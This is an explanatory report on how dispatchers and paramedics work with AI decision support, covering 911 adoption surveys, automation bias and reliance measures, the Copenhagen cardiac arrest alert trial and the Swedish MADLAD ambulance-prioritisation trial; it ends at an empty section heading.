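# How emergency responders and AI decision support work together: automation bias, feedback loops and the human in the loop

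## Emergency work, its AI tools and the terms used to study them

Emergency decision support is software that informs or advises a dispatcher, paramedic or disaster analyst but leaves the decision to that person. Emergency services have used simple versions for decades, such as scripted questions for call-takers and maps that show where the ambulances are. Newer tools use machine learning. Engineers fit a statistical model to past calls, recordings or images, and the model then estimates something about a new case, such as the chance that a patient's heart has stopped. A patient can be harmed if the person using the tool accepts a wrong estimate or doubts a correct one. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed most of the terms for these situations in aviation and industrial control rooms, and the terms apply to ambulance dispatch with small changes.

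### From the call to the response

Suppose a woman in a US city dials 911, the national emergency number, because her husband has collapsed. A call-taker answers, confirms the address and works through a set of questions, such as whether he is awake and breathing. In many large services, a second person watches the queue of open incidents and assigns crews over the radio, while in small ones one person does both jobs. The word "dispatcher" covers both.

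At this first step the dispatcher may have several AI tools on the screen. Transcription software turns the call into text, and translation software translates a caller's Spanish or Vietnamese into English. Alert software compares the conversation with recordings of earlier calls and displays a warning when it resembles, for example, a call about cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), and researchers in Copenhagen have tested cardiac arrest alerts in a randomised trial. According to CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, software in Hamilton County, Tennessee, searches calls for keywords and notifies a supervisor, who can listen in live. Wildfire sensors can also warn a centre of a possible fire without a call and send it thermal images.

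Many of the calls a centre answers are not emergencies but concern things like noise or a towed car. In one survey, reported by the trade news site EMS1, the same staff handled these calls and the urgent ones in 79% of centres. Voice assistants now handle some of the non-emergency calls. According to CISA, an assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, has run since December 2022 and processes up to 40% of calls on the administrative lines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes the same 40% as a reduction in non-emergency calls, although the calls an assistant handles still come in and only stop reaching a person. It also gives an average reduction of 36% for Monterey County. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported in August that Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is also phasing in AI for these calls.

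These assistants deal with callers directly, and no dispatcher weighs their advice, so strictly speaking they are not decision support. But they do make the important decision of whether a call on the routine line really is routine.

Once the dispatcher knows roughly what is wrong, the call needs a priority. Usually a protocol converts the caller's answers into a code that determines how fast an ambulance must leave. On a busy night, several patients may share a code while only one ambulance is free. The AI tool for this step is a risk model that scores each waiting patient from the recorded answers. The dispatcher receives a ranking, or a suggestion about which patient should get an ambulance first.

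The dispatcher then has to send a crew. Dispatch software lists the free vehicles by estimated travel time and recommends one. More elaborate models also predict where the next calls will come from, so that the recommendation does not leave a district without an ambulance. The dispatcher can choose another vehicle, for instance after hearing on the radio that a bridge has closed.

The ambulance crew that reaches the patient has better evidence than the dispatcher had on the phone. A paramedic attaches electrodes to the patient's chest, and the monitor prints the heart tracing with an automated reading, such as a suspected heart attack. Other software drafts the patient record from what the crew says aloud. The paramedic can check both against the patient, while a dispatcher whose alert contradicts the caller can do little except ask more questions. This difference affects how useful a human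 check is at each step.

In an earthquake or a flood, an analyst also takes part in the response, often far from the scene. Image software compares satellite or drone pictures from before and after the event and colours each building on a map by estimated damage. Text software sorts incoming messages into groups, such as requests for rescue and reports of blocked roads. The analyst decides which of these outputs are reliable enough to pass to the people who send teams. Software can also map emergency calls. In an example from NTIA, a building collapses and software locates the area that most calls come from. The telephone system then answers calls from that area with recorded safety and evacuation instructions before anyone hears them, while callers elsewhere reach live staff.

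### How far use has spread

The newest US figures, from December 2026, come from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey reported in *Survey* (2026) that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. A centre that uses AI has it running in daily work, while a pilot is a trial with limits on its length, its staff or the type of call. Evaluation may mean only that managers have watched a demonstration and asked for a price. The combined figure is therefore only an upper limit on actual use. It would be 42% if 5% of centres used AI and 37% were evaluating it, or if 37% used it and 5% were evaluating it.

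SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reported a larger figure the same week. It attributes the figure to research by APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications, and RapidSOS, a technology company that works with 911 centres. Both accounts name transcription, non-emergency calls and translation as the tasks to start with, so they probably describe the same survey, with "exploring" as the looser category. If so, the gap between 42% and two-thirds consists of centres that have shown interest in AI but done little else.

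Older surveys give more detail about which tools are in place. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports one in which 42% of centres were not yet using AI but wanted to, nearly the opposite of what the earlier 42% figure means. Among the centres that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants. A 2025 survey by the 911 association NENA and the software company Carbyne, the one EMS1 covered, found automated screening tools in only 4% of centres. Vendors were involved in some of these surveys and the categories do not match, so the results are a poor guide to trends. They do consistently show that software that produces text is more common than software that advises on how sick someone is. The professionals in the December survey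 seem content with that order. They wanted AI to begin with routine tasks, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. Professional guidance is still being developed. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* describes a working group, announced in October 2025, that is to write a best-practice standard for AI in emergency communications centres.

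TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* describes a narrow live deployment in New Orleans, where the agency that runs the city's 911 service uses an AI tool made by Carbyne for only one type of call. Staff can activate it only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The software then determines whether the caller is describing the same crash. If so, it can give the caller information or an update; if not, it routes the call to a human dispatcher. The agency says it has safeguards so that callers can reach a person. It had used the tool for about two years when, in the summer of 2026, a Louisiana newspaper ran a headline saying that the city would use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human. The agency objected to the headline.

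A radius of 200 metres is sensible for matching calls about a crash that forty drivers have seen. But a second crash could happen within that radius, or a caller at the first could be reporting that a car is now on fire. If the software matched such a call to the known incident, no dispatcher would be free to notice, because the tool runs only when all of them are busy. Without the tool, though, that caller would be waiting in a queue, so the fair comparison is with that wait.

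### Who decides, and what counts as following

A *human in the loop* must decide before the system's output takes effect. With the cardiac arrest alert, for example, nothing happens until the dispatcher acts on the warning. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts without waiting and can intervene. For example, software might send the nearest ambulance automatically while a dispatcher monitors the map and can recall it. In New Orleans, the calls that the tool matches have no human in the loop. They have a human on the loop only if someone watches them as they happen, which is hard to arrange when everyone in the room is already on the phone.

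*Compliance* is the share of cases in which people do what the system advises. If dispatchers send the recommended ambulance in 80 of 100 cases, compliance is 80%. An *override* is a decision that differs from the advice, as in the other 20 cases.

Researchers must decide what counts as following an alert before they can apply these definitions. A dispatcher who sees a cardiac arrest warning might ask again about the patient's breathing, which takes only a few seconds, or might start telling the caller how to do chest compressions, which commits the dispatcher to treating the call as a cardiac arrest. A study that counts either response as compliance will report a higher rate than one that counts only the second, even if the dispatchers behaved identically.

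### Errors in both directions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from the system. For example, a man with chest pain describes the classic symptoms of a heart attack, but the dispatcher moves him down the queue because the screen shows a low risk score. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a caller says that her husband is "sort of snoring", which can be the gasping of a dying patient, but no alert appears and the dispatcher assumes he is asleep.

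Omission errors are hard to count because dispatchers also missed cardiac arrests before they had alert software. If a dispatcher misses an arrest and the software gave no alert, the missing alert may have had nothing to do with the error. To show that it contributed, a researcher needs a comparison with similar calls that dispatchers handled without the software.

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance includes both commission and omission errors if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong. Under-reliance has no such subtypes, and people outside the field tend to overlook it, perhaps because a dispatcher who ignores a machine looks independent. When a dispatcher dismisses a cardiac arrest that the software detected, the result is as bad for the patient as if the dispatcher had trusted software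 that missed it.

The four combinations fit in a table, here with the cardiac arrest alert as the example.

| | Dispatcher follows the advice | Dispatcher does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | *Justified reliance.* The alert is correct, and the caller starts chest compressions. | *Under-reliance.* The alert is correct, but the dispatcher believes the caller's "he's breathing". |
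| **Advice is wrong** | *Over-reliance.* The patient has fainted, and the caller starts compressions anyway. | *Justified override.* The patient has fainted; the dispatcher asks again and dismisses the alert. |

"Right" in this table means right according to what the crew or the hospital later found. The dispatcher did not know that at the time, so a single case of over-reliance does not prove automation bias. Someone who follows a system that is correct 95 times in 100 will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and may still have weighed the evidence well. Evidence of bias comes from many cases in which people follow wrong advice that the other evidence available to them should have made them doubt.

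The table suits yes-or-no advice best, because other kinds of output can be partly right. A ranking of six patients can be right about the first and wrong about the fourth, and one mistake in a three-hundred-word transcript is harmless unless it is in the house number. The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Needless compressions may bruise a patient or break a rib, but a patient in cardiac arrest who gets none will probably die before the ambulance comes.

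### How much an alert tells the dispatcher

Four quantities describe how good an alert is. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cardiac arrests for which the software raises an alert. *Specificity* is the share of calls without a cardiac arrest for which it raises no alert. The *base rate* is how common cardiac arrest is among the calls the software examines. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are right. Dispatchers need this figure most, because they see the alert and have to guess whether it is right.

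In an invented example, software screens 10,000 calls, of which 100 are cardiac arrests, a base rate of 1%. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80 of the arrests. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 calls, which makes 495 false alerts. Dispatchers see 575 alerts, of which 80 are correct. The positive predictive value is therefore only about 14%, even though the sensitivity and specificity both sound high.

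If the same software examines only calls about unconscious patients, where the base rate is 5%, then 10,000 calls contain 500 arrests. The software flags 400 of them and raises 475 false alerts, so the positive predictive value rises to about 46% even though the model has not changed. A dispatch centre therefore cannot tell how often its staff will see a false alarm if a hospital or vendor quotes only sensitivity and specificity.

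The absence of an alert is also informative. In the first example, 9,425 calls produce no alert, and 20 of those, or about one in 470, are cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who learn from experience that no alert almost always means no arrest are right, but they will still miss those 20 arrests if they rely only on the alerts.

### Why compliance alone cannot show good reliance

Compliance is a poor measure of whether people rely on advice well, although managers like it because the software logs it automatically. For example, two hypothetical centres each receive 100 pieces of advice, 70 right and 30 wrong. Dispatchers at the first centre follow all the right advice and reject all the wrong advice. Dispatchers at the second follow 40 of the right pieces and all 30 of the wrong ones. Compliance is 70% at both, but the first centre has made no errors of reliance, while the second has made 60 by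 following 30 wrong pieces (over-reliance) and rejecting 30 right ones (under-reliance).

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that people follow, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then:

compliance = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Good reliance means a high *a* and a low *b*. Compliance is a single number, so it cannot determine both, even when *p* is known. A training course that raises compliance may have raised *a*, which helps patients, or *b*, which harms them.

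Very high or very low compliance is informative if someone has measured how often the advice is right. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right and dispatchers follow only 50, they must have rejected at least 40 right ones. If 80 are right and dispatchers follow 95, they must have followed at least 15 wrong ones. In the earlier example, where only 14% of alerts were correct, full compliance would mean acting on about 86 false alarms in every 100 alerts, so low compliance could reflect good judgment.

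Measuring how often the advice is right takes the most work, because a centre has to link each call to the ambulance record or the hospital diagnosis, and some patients never get either. Even complete data don't show whether the advice changed anything. A dispatcher who had already recognised a cardiac arrest when the alert appeared will count as having followed it, although the outcome would have been the same without the software. To find out whether the advice made a difference, researchers can record the dispatcher's judgment before the advice appears, which is practical in a laboratory but awkward on a live call. They can also show the alerts for a random half of calls and compare the two halves.

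## Alerts during emergency calls

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran a randomised trial of such alerts from September 2018 to December 2019. Software analysed emergency calls live, and when it suspected a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see a warning or not. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that dispatchers did not recognise significantly more arrests with the warnings than without them. The researchers concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and later papers attributed this to distrust. The result may have other explanations, because most alerts in the trial were false and dispatchers recognised most of the arrests without help.

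### How the software produces an alert

In Copenhagen, the police answer calls to 112, the European emergency number, and transfer medical calls to a dispatcher at the ambulance service. The dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training for the job. The same dispatcher questions the caller, explains how to do chest compressions and sends the ambulance, so an alert reaches someone who can act on it directly.

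The software comes from the Danish company Corti, which also supplies Seattle's fire department. Its two main parts are a speech recognition model, which transcribes the call, and a classifier, which uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. The classifier updates its estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. Corti trained the system on recordings of calls from 2014.

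The project's leader explained the process to a team of ethicists, clinicians, lawyers and engineers who examined the system with the people running it (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, 2021). If the caller says the patient is unconscious, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest goes up. If the caller then mentions blue lips, it goes up again. Once it passes a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen, without reasons or a level of confidence. Below the threshold, the screen doesn't change, because the software has no message for "probably not an arrest".

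An earlier version of the software also used background sounds. A dying patient's gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, but passing buses and chairs scraping across a floor sound similar and set off many false alerts. The developers therefore restricted the software to spoken words. A dispatcher can still hear the gasping, so the dispatcher and the software each have some evidence that the other lacks.

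With a lower alert threshold, the system detects more cardiac arrests but also gives more false alerts. The Copenhagen team prioritised detecting arrests because it considered a missed one far worse than a false alert, though it also worried that too many false alerts would ruin the system's credibility. Zicari and colleagues could find no justification for the exact balance the team chose.

Accounts differ on what dispatchers had to do when an alert appeared. According to Blomberg and colleagues, they could ignore it, but if they heeded it they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Zicari and colleagues and *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describe a milder rule, under which the dispatcher asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and then decides. Trial investigators co-wrote both of these papers, so the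 discrepancy is hard to attribute to second-hand reporting. It affects how compliance is judged, because a dispatcher who spends twenty seconds repeating the two questions has followed the milder rule but broken the strict one.

### What the trial found

The case for the trial came from a test on old recordings. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software detected 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers who took the calls had recognised 72.5%. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. The test compared the software alone with dispatchers alone, so it could not show how dispatchers would respond to an alert.

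During the trial the service received 226,130 calls. The software processed only 169,049 of these calls because the servers were too small for the load and were sometimes down. It flagged a possible cardiac arrest in 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the random draw. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls. In the other 2,661, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not display it.

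The researchers then checked each call against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and removed 4,588. Most were false alerts, meaning the registry had no record of an arrest. Other exclusions included repeat calls about the same patient and calls in which someone had started chest compressions before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = .15).

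The alerts did not make dispatchers faster at recognising cardiac arrest, which took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the system suppressed the alert, they recognised the arrest about 22 seconds after it would have appeared. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% of calls without them, a difference that chance could explain.

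In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests, which is the gap the software was meant to close. They recognised about 90 others but gave no compression instructions. Some of these callers may have been unable to reach the patient, and others were health professionals who may not have needed instructions. Even so, an alert that shows only "suspected cardiac arrest" cannot help on a call where the dispatcher already suspects one.

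### Why most alerts were false

Most alerts were false for the same reason as in the invented example of 10,000 calls: cardiac arrest is rare. The general formula for the share of alerts that are right is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of all calls that produce a correct alert, and the bottom line is the share that produce any alert. Of the 169,049 calls that the software processed, 1,110 were confirmed arrests that happened before the ambulance arrived, a base rate of 0.66%. With the software's sensitivity of 85.0% and specificity of 97.4%, the formula gives:

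(0.850 × 0.0066) ÷ [(0.850 × 0.0066) + (0.026 × 0.9934)] ≈ 0.18

The same calculation for dispatchers working without the software gives about 56%. In numbers of calls, the comparison looks like this:

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Arrests detected, out of 1,110 | about 944 | about 860 |
| False alarms among the other 167,939 calls | about 4,370 | about 670 |
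| Positive predictive value | about 18% | about 56% |

The software found some 84 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised about 3,700 more false alarms, because its specificity was 2.2 percentage points lower across nearly 168,000 calls.

Many of the false alarms were understandable. In *When the machine is wrong*, a later analysis of the system's errors, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found that callers had described the patient as unconscious in 28% of the false alarms. In another 13%, the patient had been dead too long to be revived. An alert about an unconscious patient with a pulse is wrong, but it draws attention to someone who may well need an ambulance fast.

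### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

An 18% chance of cardiac arrest is about 27 times the chance for an average call, and a dispatcher who knew nothing else should act on it. But the dispatcher has also heard the caller, so it is more useful to know how often the alert is right when the dispatcher still thinks it is wrong.

Blomberg and colleagues used the trial data to estimate roughly what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, including those the system suppressed. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, but they would also have sent the full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The other false alerts concerned calls that already received that response.

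Whether 3% is enough depends on what the two mistakes cost. If *p* is the chance that the alert is right, acting on it makes sense when:

benefit of catching a missed arrest ÷ cost of a needless response > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The benefit has to be about 4.6 times the cost if *p* = 18%, and about 28 times the cost if *p* = 3.4%. A life is worth far more than 28 ambulance trips, but recognising one more arrest usually doesn't save a life, because fewer than one in ten of these patients survive overall. A physician-staffed vehicle sent to someone who has fainted may also be unavailable when another patient needs it. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the benefit is large enough.

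Under a milder protocol, the dispatcher responds to an alert by asking two more questions. This takes a few seconds, which even a 3% chance of a missed cardiac arrest easily justifies. A dispatcher can therefore show good judgment by not sending an ambulance on the basis of an alert alone, but ignoring the alert entirely is much harder to defend.

Zicari and colleagues question whether dispatchers should be free to ignore alerts. They argue that, because the software is more sensitive than dispatchers, letting people overrule its alerts can be expected to result in more deaths than making compliance compulsory. In the trial, full compliance would have led to 54 more cardiac arrests being recognised, but it would also have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. A service with spare ambulances might accept that increase, but one that already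 keeps seriously ill patients waiting might not, and the calculation doesn't include what happens to those patients.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, is a decline in people's response to warnings after many have turned out to be false or unimportant. Zicari and colleagues list it among the risks of the Copenhagen system. It may occur both because the volume of warnings wears down people's attention and because people learn how seldom the warnings are right and take them less seriously.

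The number of alerts is an unlikely cause here. The service had about 65 dispatchers, so the 2,581 displayed alerts come to roughly 40 per dispatcher over sixteen months, or two to three a month. It is more plausible that dispatchers learned to doubt the alerts. About 33 of those 40 would have been false, so a dispatcher would have had good reason to doubt the next one.

That experience was also incomplete. Zicari and colleagues found no structured way for ambulance crews to report their findings to dispatchers. If the caller said that the patient was sitting up and talking, the dispatcher knew at once that the alert was false. But a dispatcher who wrongly dismissed an alert might never hear that the patient had been in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers could therefore have come to think the alerts were even less accurate than they were.

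Fewer false alerts would help, and Blomberg and colleagues recommend improving the software's specificity. If specificity rose from 97.4% to 99% while sensitivity stayed at 85%, positive predictive value would double to about 36%. But raising the alert threshold would probably also lower sensitivity, and the software could then miss some cardiac arrests that dispatchers also miss.

### How much the alerts could have improved

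The trial randomised only calls in which the software had already detected a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the confirmed arrests in these calls, so perfect compliance with the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. However, the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a difference of 10 points.

The 10 points came from the 2019 study, where it was the approximate gap between the software's sensitivity and the dispatchers' across all arrests. But the software and the dispatchers often recognise the same arrests. Of the 772 arrests that the software detected in the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had missed 117, or 15%. Even on those figures, a gain of 10 points would have required the alerts to help dispatchers recognise two out of every three arrests they had missed. By the time of the trial, the share that dispatchers missed had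 fallen to 9.5%.

The trial may have contributed to that fall. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, after training sessions and a pilot month in which every alert appeared on screen. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them. This would have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the alerts' benefit. Four years of other changes at the service could also explain the improvement since 2014.

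In the trial, dispatchers missed 6.9% of arrests with alerts and 9.5% without, a gain of 2.6 percentage points. If that difference is real, the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, applied to the published counts, gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The data are therefore equally consistent with alerts that had no effect and alerts that dispatchers used in most of the cases where it mattered. A trial would need roughly 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group, about five times as many as the Copenhagen trial had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points.

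The result on speed is harder to dismiss. The software raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, but almost none of that time was saved. Dispatchers seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were convinced themselves. They may have doubted the software. They may also have been following the milder protocol, under which they were supposed to ask again.

### The harm that the main analysis could not show

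The trial's main analysis could not detect commission errors, such as needless chest compressions after a false alert, because the researchers removed false alerts before comparing the groups. The primary outcome covered only how dispatchers responded to actual cardiac arrests.

The trial also randomized false alerts, displaying 2,122 and suppressing 2,161. If the displayed alerts had misled dispatchers, needless full responses would have been more common in that group. But Blomberg and colleagues report the response to false alerts only for both groups combined, with 35.5% receiving less than the full response. The trial therefore provides no evidence that dispatchers resisted the software's mistakes.

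### What is known about the dispatchers' reasons

Nobody has published interviews in which the Copenhagen dispatchers explain how they treated the alerts. Zicari and colleagues interviewed the project's leader and offered several hypotheses that still need testing. Dispatchers may have distrusted the alert or paid it too little attention. Managers may have introduced it in a way that made it seem meant to expose incompetence. The researchers also wondered whether the alert should have made a sound, and whether the dispatchers, who had helped design it, had preferred a version that put little pressure on them.

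Amann and colleagues developed the distrust hypothesis after four workshops with the system's initiators and outside experts. They point to the many false positives and to the lack of any explanation or confidence level, which left dispatchers unable to judge whether to believe a particular alert. This is plausible, but again it comes from people other than the dispatchers. The same paper states that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted on" the alerts, which the published results do not show. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, and it is impossible to tell from this how many of those they would have missed without the alert.

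Comparing dispatchers might have helped to separate the explanations. If distrust was the cause, dispatchers who had seen many false alerts should have responded less to the next one. The researchers chose not to compare them, partly to protect their cooperation with the staff. Each dispatcher also handles only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, too few for a reliable comparison.

### Evidence since the trial

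The Copenhagen trial is the only randomised trial to have tested alerts during emergency calls. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, and the Copenhagen trial was the only randomised one. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 and found one other randomised trial of AI in dispatch, a Swedish study of which patient should get the ambulance first. The same review rated the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns" about bias.

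The 2023 error analysis shows which arrests the software misses, which the trial could not. In 31% of them the caller described an entirely different condition, in 28% the caller said that the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. Dispatchers struggle with the same calls. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that the most frequently reported obstacle to recognition is gasping that callers mistake for breathing, and that language barriers also make recognition less likely. In the 2014 recordings, the software and the dispatchers both missed 136 of the 918 arrests, so an alert of this kind would not have helped those patients. Dispatchers may even do better than the software on calls in English or German, because the software was trained only on Danish.

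Other studies have also compared software with dispatchers without testing the two together. In a retrospective Swedish study that Lee and colleagues summarise, the software detected 86% of cardiac arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) and Corti, describes pilots in France and Italy. The Italian version of the software detected 3.9 percentage points more of the arrests than call-takers did, but its false-positive rate was 3.49%, compared with their 0.53%. About 42% of the calls in the Italian data were cardiac arrests. At Copenhagen's base rate, 1,000 live calls would include only six or seven arrests, and the same software would raise about 35 false alerts.

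Some later accounts make the trial sound like a success. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) says the trial "further validated" real-time support and quotes the 93.1% and 90.5% without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant. This reading is as poorly supported as the claim that dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts.

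Copenhagen began using the system regularly in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial's results appeared. Corti's *Capital Region of Denmark using AI to improve patient care* reports that it helps identify an average of 10% more cases than human dispatchers. It also quotes Freddy Lippert, one of the trial's investigators, who came to support the system and accepts that it leads to some unnecessary responses. In the trial, the software alone detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised only 2.6 percentage points more than those who did not.

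## Recommendations on which patient gets the ambulance

In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who followed an alert sometimes sent a full emergency response to a patient who did not need one. The other randomised trial of AI in live dispatch, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), tested advice that required no extra ambulance. When an ambulance became free and at least two patients were waiting for it, the software marked the patient it rated at highest risk. The trial reported that dispatchers who saw the mark chose the sickest patient somewhat more often. They would probably have done better still if they had followed it every time.

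### Choosing between waiting patients

The MADLAD trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in the Swedish region of Uppsala. A second region, Västmanland, joined in June 2024. The two regions have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. In each dispatch centre, two or three nurses answer the calls and one ambulance dispatcher assigns the vehicles. The nurse works through a rule-based questionnaire that ends in priority 1 (lights and sirens), priority 2 (a less urgent ambulance) or a referral to other care.

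Both services usually keep an ambulance in reserve for priority 1 calls, so the queues form mainly among priority 2 patients. The trial covered only adults in that group. Their median age was 77 and their median wait for dispatch was 45 minutes. Nurses had judged them low priority over the telephone, but some turned out to be quite ill.

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen, and a server randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In the control group, the server calculated and stored the risk scores but did not show them. In the other group, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score, red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was not. The dispatcher could click on the mark for more about the assessment.

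Then, before deciding, dispatchers in both groups talked to the nurses who had taken the calls. This conversation is a real check because the nurse heard the caller, while the software works mainly from what the nurse typed.

Dispatchers were supposed to exclude any situation in which something other than medical need should decide, such as when an ambulance was much closer to one patient, a patient was lying outdoors in the cold, or health staff were already at one of the addresses. They also excluded calls that came in more than 30 minutes apart. The trial therefore tested the advice where it was most likely to be relevant, and it provides little evidence about overrides because of geography.

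### How the software ranks patients

The model uses gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It has 2,367 inputs. Of these, 1,432 are words and two-word phrases that occurred more than 500 times in the free-text notes, and 861 each represent a particular answer to a question in the nurse's questionnaire. The rest cover the type of call, the patient's age and sex, the location and the time. Counting words and pairs loses much of a sentence's structure. In an English version, "no chest pain" would contain the pair "chest pain", just as a note about a heart attack might.

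From these inputs the model estimates the chance of four outcomes and combines them with fixed weights:

| Predicted outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew finds something abnormal in its first check of airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness | 4 |
| The ambulance drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment, such as oxygen or medication, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
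| The patient is admitted within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

The first outcome has as much weight as the other three combined. If the score is a simple weighted sum, a patient with estimated chances of 30%, 10%, 50% and 40% for the four outcomes scores 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.3. A second patient, with chances of 20%, 10%, 60% and 50%, scores 2.1. The first patient gets the mark, although the second is more likely to need treatment and a hospital bed.

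In their main analysis, Spangler and colleagues judged the decisions by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS 2) rather than by these four outcomes. Hospitals and ambulance crews calculate this score from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score on the crew's first measurements. Crews take these measurements before deciding on treatment and transport, and the model had not trained on them, so the software had no built-in advantage over the dispatchers. NEWS 2 is not fully independent of the software, though, because the researchers had chosen the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the risk score behave like NEWS in older data.

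### What the trial found

The main analysis covered 1,245 situations with 2,764 patients, so most of them were a choice between two people.

| How the first ambulance was assigned | Sickest patient chosen |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| Always to the patient the tool marked (estimated) | 72.2% |

Random choice is correct more than half the time because the researchers accepted either choice when two patients had the same NEWS. Dispatchers working without the tool beat random choice by only 6.8 percentage points, and the tool raised their margin to 12.6. Spangler and colleagues suggest that the margin was small without the tool because assessing patients by telephone is hard and because NEWS may not capture everything that makes an ambulance urgent.

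The gain of 5.8 percentage points means about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The odds ratio is 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 (p = 0.047). Given the control group's 62.5%, that interval corresponds to a gain of between 0 and about 10.6 percentage points.

Two secondary results also favored the tool. When the researchers scored patients by the four outcomes the model predicts, dispatchers chose the sickest patient in 69.6% of situations with the tool and 63.0% without it. This analysis covered only Uppsala, because the hospital data from Västmanland were too hard to collect. The average gap in NEWS between the patient who got the ambulance and those who waited was 1.08 points with the tool and 0.62 without it, but chance could explain this difference (p = 0.086).

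Dispatchers also decided faster with the tool. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The mark may have helped dispatchers settle easy cases quickly, or it may have cut short a useful conversation with the nurse.

These figures measure which patients were sickest when the crew arrived, not whether patients fared better. A patient with a NEWS of 4 who waits behind one with a score of 3 may come to no harm.

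### How firm the result is

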